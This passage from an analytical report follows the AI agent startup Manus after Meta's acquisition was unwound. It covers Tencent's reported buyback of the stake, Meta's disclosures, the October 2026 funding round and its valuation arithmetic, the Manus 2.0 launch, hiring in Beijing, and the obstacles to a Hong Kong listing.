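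A minority shareholder can still have a lot of influence. In a Singapore company, major decisions such as changing the constitution need three quarters of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than a quarter can block them. In a Cayman Islands company, the usual threshold is two thirds, so blocking takes more than a third. Investors also negotiate board seats and veto rights that don't depend on the size of their stake. None of the coverage describes the rights Tencent received.

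Manus would keep operating independently, based in Singapore, and would not become part of Tencent, according to Инк's and The Decoder's summaries of the Financial Times report. The May and June reports had described a joint venture in China. The two plans may differ only in timing, since the investors could buy the existing company first and move its legal home later. They still hoped to list Manus in Hong Kong eventually, for which it would probably have to restructure to satisfy Chinese regulators.

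### Tencent's reasons

Tencent had invested in Manus in late 2024, and Xiao had built tools for Tencent's WeChat at his first company. According to Инк, he was also among the first outsiders to test an agent that Tencent was building into WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. Meta still owned Manus when the Financial Times reported this, so Xiao may well have been helping Tencent test an agent while working for Meta.

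The WeChat agent is also the main commercial reason given in the reports for Tencent's involvement. Bloomberg reported, in the article carried by The Star, that Tencent had recently launched a prototype that could eventually run errands for users across the millions of applications in its ecosystem. Manus had built a paid agent that did similar work on the open web, and it had more than a year of experience with customers. Bloomberg wrote that Manus could give Tencent access to valuable agent technology as it tried to catch up in AI.

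A minority stake would not obviously provide that access. An investor in an independent company does not get its code, and directors generally have to act in the company's interest, not that of the investor who appointed them. Tencent would need a license or a joint project with Manus, and no report mentions either. Tencent might also learn informally from regular contact with the founders, as it presumably did when Xiao tested its agent.

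The purchase also fits Tencent's habit of investing in AI companies that it does not run. Tencent has also backed DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to Bloomberg. If one of these companies becomes very successful, Tencent benefits even if its own products fall behind. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) reports that the newspaper China Business Journal pointed out that the shares might be cheap after Manus's rapid growth.

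Another reason for Tencent to help was that it depends on the Chinese government's goodwill for nearly all of its business, and the government wanted the sale to Meta reversed. The reports mostly leave this reason implicit. A purchase of under $600 million would be a small expense for a company of Tencent's size, even if it expected little from Manus.

### Why a Chinese buyer suited Beijing

China's published order gave no reasons. The Financial Times, as summarized by Инк, reported that officials had described Meta's purchase as an attempt to bring China's technological base under foreign control. Bloomberg wrote that regulators feared a "hollowing out" of key technologies such as AI. If foreign control was the problem, a group of buyers led by Tencent would solve it, even with Manus still in Singapore.

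The legal position would also be simpler. The security review applies to foreign investment, so a purchase by investors whom the regulators regard as Chinese should not need another review. Tencent's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, as Manus's parent was, but its headquarters, management and main business are in China. These facts would matter more than its place of registration under the "substance over form" approach that Chinese lawyers used to defend the April order.

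Tencent's purchase of the shares previously held by Benchmark, an American investor, did not strictly restore the original ownership. But regulators had reportedly refused to let new investors in, which would have left only the former owners to buy them, and Tencent could most easily afford to. Beijing also had little reason to insist on an American shareholder, especially after telling other AI companies not to accept American money without approval.

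Chinese ownership alone would not keep the technology in China, because the founders could still hire more engineers in Singapore or later sell to another foreign buyer. But Tencent would probably oppose a sale that Beijing disliked, and it might have enough votes to block one. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet's *騰訊據報擬購回Meta所持Manus部分股份，成其最大股東，紅杉中國等參與收購* described the purchase as the latest step in the authorities' effort to keep Manus under domestic control.

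### What it could mean for business abroad

The same change could cause trouble for Manus outside China, where all of its customers were. Meta promised when it bought the company that no Chinese ownership would remain, which Fortune (2025) expected to help it avoid angering American politicians and regulators. The buyback restored the Chinese owners and apparently gave them a larger share than before, because Tencent took over the stake of the main American investor.

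That transfer could have given Chinese companies more than half of Manus, in which case Manus could lose access to Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund together probably held less than 45 percent before the sale to Meta, and adding Benchmark's shares brings the maximum to just under 60 percent. Both figures are upper limits, so the actual total after the buyback may still be below half.

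The 50% threshold also matters under the American rules on transfers of sensitive personal data, which generally treat a foreign company as Chinese if Chinese companies own at least that much of it. Manus's American customers and data suppliers would therefore have reason to ask how much of the company each owner holds. The rules are also one possible reason Manus deleted data in August.

Tencent's investment might also put off large American companies that are choosing an agent to read their email and documents. In January 2025 the US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of companies it considers linked to China's military. Tencent called the listing a mistake. The list mainly restricts military purchasing, and a minority investment would not automatically put Manus on it. None of the coverage names a customer that left Manus because of Tencent.

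### Did the purchase close?

On August 11 Manus announced that it would resume operations as an independent company, Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 12)* (2026) reported. A day later Caixin Global published the most direct evidence of the purchase. A person close to Manus told the outlet that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG were among the investors who had bought the company back for $2 billion, and that Tencent had acquired Benchmark's former stake.

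On August 14, however, Chinese-language summaries of a report by the Japanese magazine Nikkei Asia still described the purchase as something yet to happen. According to 凤凰网科技, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund would buy shares from Meta for roughly what Meta had paid. Tencent had not responded to a request for comment. etnet, which combined the Nikkei Asia and Caixin reports, also wrote that Tencent would acquire Benchmark's former shares.

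Both versions could be accurate. Buyers usually sign an agreement and exchange the money and shares at a later closing, once they have met its conditions. Caixin Global's source may have been describing a signed agreement as a purchase. The data deletion is weak evidence for a late closing. If Manus was deleting data to avoid transferring it to a Chinese-owned company, it had to finish before the new owners took over. The closing would then fall between the end of the deletion in late August and September 1, when Manus declared itself independent. This is a guess, and nobody has published a date.

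Manus's own statements establish some of the facts, and the rest still depends on unnamed sources:

| Claim | Best evidence | Confirmed by a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Manus operates independently of Meta | Manus's statement of September 1 | Yes |
| Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund own shares again | Manus's statement in October, which named them as existing shareholders | Yes |
| Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake | A person close to Manus, cited by Caixin Global; later reporting in The Business Times | No |
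| Tencent is the largest shareholder | The same person | No |
| The price was $2 billion | The same person; Nikkei Asia reported a similar price | No |
| Size of each stake | None | No |
| Closing date | None | No |

Manus's October statement effectively confirmed that its former owners had returned, although it did not use the word "buyback". Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund had sold their entire stakes to Meta in December, so if they were existing shareholders in October, they must have acquired shares again in between.

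The statement does not establish the price. The range of $2 billion to $3 billion for the original price came from an unnamed source cited by Reuters, but etnet wrongly attributes it to Meta.

Less than $2 billion may have changed hands. If Meta still owed the founders or other sellers part of the original price, the two sides could have cancelled that debt and exchanged only the difference. In that case, "$2 billion buyback" might accurately describe the valuation but not the cash Meta received.

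### What Meta has disclosed

Meta's executives have said very little about Manus to investors. During Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on April 29, two days after China's order, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked about the status of the deal and the technology. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, replied that Meta was "still working through the details" and had no update. In her prepared remarks, she warned that legal and regulatory problems in the European Union and the United States could significantly affect Meta's results, but she did not mention China.

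Nobody mentioned Manus during Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on July 29, although the reports about Tencent were less than three weeks old. Anmuth asked about other subjects, and Mark Zuckerberg talked at length about the personal agents Meta was about to release.

The July call provides a little indirect evidence about whether Meta took a loss on Manus. By the end of June, Meta knew it had to give up the company and had reportedly discussed a price of about $2 billion. If it had paid much more than that in December, it would probably have had to write down the difference at that point. Li singled out $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance costs for the quarter. She would probably also have mentioned a $1 billion loss on Manus, so the highest estimate of the original price, $3 billion, is a little less likely. A loss of a few hundred million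 dollars could easily have gone unmentioned.

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report required by American law, states that Meta paid $372 million in cash for acquisitions from January to March and still owed $2.169 billion for acquisitions of businesses and intangible assets. Meta's financial statements do not link either amount to a particular deal, so they do not confirm the original price of Manus. The amount owed is close to the reported price, but it may cover several purchases, including licenses.

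The timing also suggests that most of the $2.169 billion was for something else. Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund and Benchmark had reportedly all received their money by late April. Meta spent only $372 million on all acquisitions between January and March, so it must have paid most of a $2 billion price either in the last days of December or in April. December is more likely, because buyers normally pay when a deal closes. Goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, rose by only $214 million in the January to March quarter. A young software company like Manus would normally add far more, which suggests that Meta had already recorded the purchase by December 31.

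The buyback would belong in Meta's results for July to September. Meta would record a gain if the buyers paid more than the value of Manus in Meta's accounts, and a loss if they paid less. In the highlights of those results, Meta (2026) adjusted its profit for one unusual item, a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. A $500 million loss on Manus would have been about 4 percent of the quarter's $12.99 billion operating income, small enough for Meta to leave out of the highlights.

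Meta's headline cash figures also cannot show whether the buyers paid. Meta calculates free cash flow as operating cash flow minus capital spending, which excludes money from selling a company. Its total cash and securities fell from $90.3 billion to $82.45 billion over the quarter, but a $2 billion payment from Tencent and the other buyers could have arrived without showing in that total.

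## New money and a return to China (September to December 2026)

Manus raised more than $500 million five weeks after it became independent again. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced the funding round on October 8, 2026. The round was led by two new investors, the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, a venture capital firm with a long record in China. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

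The terms were much better than those the founders had discussed in May, when outsiders would have received about half of Manus for $1 billion and the cash would have gone to Meta. In October, if the reported valuation is right, investors received about an eighth of the company for $500 million, and Manus kept the cash.

A person close to the buyback told Lianhe Zaobao (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*) that the whole sum was new money for the company. The person said Tencent, HSG and others had raised fresh funds to repay Meta, and then organized the October round.

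Regulators had reportedly kept new investors out of the buyback. They had probably accepted the deal by then, since they let Boyu and IDG invest, but no agency has said so publicly. Another source told Lianhe Zaobao that the travel restrictions on the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had ended. Both men appeared at a Manus product launch in Singapore in September, according to *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026), an AFP report on Boursorama.

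IDG's investment is also a clue to what the April order prohibited. Lianhe Zaobao describes IDG as a dollar fund. If it bought its shares with foreign money, regulators cannot have read the order as a ban on every foreign shareholder. But IDG could have invested in yuan, and which of its funds took part has not been reported.

### The $4 billion valuation

Butterfly Effect did not disclose its valuation or its plans for the money, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026). The $4 billion valuation comes from Bloomberg's September report, whose unnamed sources said the terms could still change. They expected a $500 million round, close to what Manus announced, so the valuation probably didn't change much either.

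Bloomberg's report, as published in The Business Times, does not specify whether the $4 billion valuation includes the new cash. Lianhe Zaobao calls it post-money but gives no source for this. TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* also calls it post-money and attributes the figure to several media reports from mid-September.

The difference matters to an investor who sold 10 percent of Manus to Meta for $200 million and bought it back for the same sum. Assume that:

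- the investor paid no tax or fees and did not invest in October;
- the $4 billion is post-money;
- Manus issued exactly $500 million of new shares, and no others.

The old shares would then make up $3.5 billion of the $4 billion, or 87.5 percent of the company. The investor's stake would shrink from 10 percent to 8.75 percent and be worth $350 million.

That is a paper gain of $150 million, or 75 percent. The valuation doubled, but the investor's stake did not double in value because $500 million of the increase was cash from the October investors. Other estimates based on a simple doubling need the same correction. If Tencent paid $300 million for Benchmark's former stake, the most it is likely to have cost, it gained about $225 million on those shares, not $300 million. Meta missed a gain of about $1.5 billion, not $2 billion.

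| Case | Stake after the round | Value of the stake | Gain since the buyback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion is post-money; no new investment | 8.75 percent | $350 million | $150 million on $200 million |
| $4 billion is pre-money; no new investment | About 8.9 percent | $400 million | $200 million on $200 million |
| $4 billion is post-money; the investor adds $50 million | 10 percent | $400 million | $150 million on $250 million |

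Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again, so their stakes shrank by less than they would have otherwise, or not at all. None has disclosed how much it invested. Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *Manus母企蝴蝶效應完成新一輪逾5億美元上市前融資 博裕投資、IDG資本領投* mentions earlier reports that the battery maker CATL had discussed investing, but Manus did not name CATL among the investors.

Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned in Lianhe Zaobao against comparing the $4 billion directly with Meta's price. Meta reportedly paid $2 billion in cash for the whole company. The October investors bought a small part of it, and the $4 billion comes from valuing every share at the price they paid. This often overstates a company's value, because investors in such rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid first if someone buys the company cheaply.

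The $4 billion valuation was 8 to 10 times the run rate reported in June, or about 7 to 9 times excluding the $500 million in cash. But the June figure was four months old by October, and Manus had since lost Meta's distribution and cancelled many subscriptions during the data deletion. Manus has not published a newer figure. The valuation would be about 13 times a run rate of $300 million, or 4 times the $1 billion that some investors had seen projected for 2026.

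The price was not unusual for a Chinese agent company. Evoken, which makes the design agent Lovart, was raising money at a $3 billion valuation in September, according to The Business Times.

### Manus 2.0 and Cue

Manus had a new product to show investors before it announced the round on October 8. Its blog dates the launch of version 2.0 of its agent to September 28 (Manus, 2026). *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) places the launch "a few days before" the announcement, but by the blog's date it was ten days before.

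The main technical change is Cascade, a new version of the software around the AI models. It brings in specialized tools only when a task needs them. In one configuration Manus tested, Cascade used 23.2 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), finished tasks in 28.2 percent less time and cost 32 percent less to run, according to the launch post reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026). Manus did not describe the configuration, so the savings on ordinary tasks could be quite different.

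Tunguz had put Manus's direct costs at half of its revenue. If those costs fell by 32 percent and prices stayed the same, Manus would have 66 percent of its revenue left after paying them, not far below the level of listed software companies. This is the best case, because some direct costs have nothing to do with running the agent, and competition could force Manus to cut its prices. Lee also singled out the lower costs. As agents become common, she expects investors to care less about the technology alone and more about margins, customer retention and sales channels.

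Manus 2.0 also includes a video editor, tools for making games, and automations triggered by events such as an incoming email.

Cue is a separate app for personal agents. Each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, and can spend money within a budget the user sets. Several agents can share a group chat and pass work to one another. At launch, people needed an invitation code to use Cue. AFP compared the app to Meta's Muse.

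Manus is very unlikely to have built all of this in the four weeks after it became independent. It had introduced Cloud Computer, one of the features in the 2.0 announcement, on its blog on April 30, when Meta still owned the company. The launch therefore shows little about how quickly Manus can develop products by itself, but it suggests that the company left Meta with working code and enough engineers to finish a large release.

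The launch post does not name the language models behind Manus 2.0, so it does not show whether Manus still had access to Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule. The person close to the buyback told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominated Manus's ownership, which made the question more pressing.

A day after the launch, Manus introduced Flex, which lets customers connect their own accounts with model providers and pay those providers directly. Manus might then depend less on its own contracts with providers, although a provider could still refuse to let its models run inside a Chinese-owned product.

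### Hiring in Beijing

On the day it launched Manus 2.0, the company said it was building a team to develop products for mainland China and that its work with Chinese model developers was progressing steadily. It was hiring for 11 positions, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026). By October 8 it was advertising 17, all in Beijing, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Xiao said more than 1,000 résumés arrived in a single day after the launch.

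Manus also promised a Chinese version in 2025, but this time it is hiring people to build one. The commercial case is less obvious. Xiao has said that customers abroad pay far more for software, and in China Manus would compete with the agent that Tencent, its largest outside shareholder, is building into WeChat. Manus may also want a Chinese business because it would please regulators and support a Hong Kong listing.

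Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus had gone through more of a reorganization than a rebirth, one that tied it more closely to Beijing. In her view, the Singapore headquarters remains, but its role has changed as the company turns back toward China.

The shift to Beijing still seems to be at an early stage. A Lianhe Zaobao commentary on December 3 described Singapore as a key base for the overseas business, with just over 100 employees, and reported that Manus had also stayed in Japan and San Francisco. Manus had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco a year earlier, so it seems to have kept or replaced most of its overseas team. So far the Beijing team is an addition to that workforce, but the company's center will gradually move to Beijing if it keeps advertising all its new jobs there.

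### Xiao's new company

On November 30 Xiao registered another company in Beijing, 北京蝴蝶新生科技有限公司 (roughly "Butterfly Rebirth Technology"). He is its legal representative and only shareholder. Its registered capital is 1,000 yuan, about $150, and its stated business includes AI software, according to company records cited by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News.

The new company has one owner and almost no capital. It is not the joint venture proposed in May and June, which was meant to own Manus, and the reports don't connect it to the shares the investors bought from Meta.

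Outside observers cited by UDN think Xiao may want the new company for the mainland product. The original Beijing company has been through the sale to Meta, the ban and the buyback, and a company without that history would be easier to use. This is plausible, but Manus has not explained the registration.

Investors could later buy into the company, which would turn it into something like the proposed joint venture. It could instead become the local company in a variable interest entity structure, which would keep the offshore parent in place. The founder often owns this kind of local company on paper. The registration alone is consistent with either arrangement.

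### Prospects for a Hong Kong listing

The buyback plans had included a Hong Kong listing, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in October that Manus would not begin the process until at least 2027. Hong Kong Commercial Daily called the October round "pre-IPO" financing and wrote that the company was exploring a restructuring for a listing. Lianhe Zaobao wrote in a December commentary that nothing more had come of the idea.

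The company's structure is one obstacle, because China's securities regulator, the CSRC, reportedly no longer allows overseas listings by red chips set up after its 2023 rules. Butterfly Effect would struggle to argue that its structure is older. Beijing Red Butterfly, founded a few months after the rules, had become the company behind Monica, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Manus繼DS後竄紅，背後公司叫「蝴蝶效應」* (2025). The same article reports that Xiao gave up his shares in the original Beijing company in 2023, which conflicts with Chambers's report that he held a 28 percent stake in early 2025.

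Manus is also unlikely to get an exception. In the Reuters report published by The Straits Times, a person familiar with the matter said some red chips had continued to apply without restructuring, but most had failed to convince the CSRC that they needed an offshore company. If Manus starts moving to China in 2027 and the move takes six to 12 months, the estimate given for Moonshot, it will have difficulty listing before the end of that year.

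Listing in Hong Kong had also become harder. Companies raised HK$404 billion through IPOs there in the first ten months of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, but the CSRC had slowed approvals since September, especially for AI, chip and robot companies. In early November it told investment banks to pause IPOs until markets recovered, according to Reuters' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports* (2026), which cites three people who spoke to the Financial Times.

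Shares in Chinese AI companies fell sharply that month, and they fell faster after Anthropic's record IPO in the United States. The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the model developer Z.AI had lost more than 85 percent of its value since June and that its smaller rival MiniMax had fallen below its issue price. Z.AI's shares had first risen by 2,000 percent, so even after an 85 percent fall they would be worth about three times their value before the rise.

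Two other AI companies, StepFun and the computing provider Infinigence, have since suspended their plans to list. They did so after China's anti-corruption agency announced on November 24 that it was investigating Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026). A Shanghai state investment company had backed both companies. No report connects Manus with Chen or with Shanghai's state funds, but analysts expected the case to slow approvals for technology companies further.

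Moonshot was still heading for a Hong Kong IPO in the first quarter of 2027, after a private round that valued it at about $50 billion. The IPO's reception should give Manus a better idea of what investors will pay, although Moonshot trains its own models and Manus does not.

Manus has more than $500 million in new cash and can probably afford to wait, but its investors will eventually want to sell their shares. After the Meta case, they can hardly count on another American buyer. Lee expects Chinese technology companies to rely more on Chinese capital and to list in Chinese markets so that their backers can cash out. A sale to a Chinese company such as Tencent would be another option.

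The investors who took part in the buyback could withstand a larger fall in Manus's valuation than those who invested in October. The investor in the earlier example paid $200 million for what is now 8.75 percent of the company, so the valuation could fall by about 43 percent, to about $2.3 billion, before that investor lost money. If Boyu and IDG paid a price based on a $4 billion valuation, any fall would leave them with a loss on paper.
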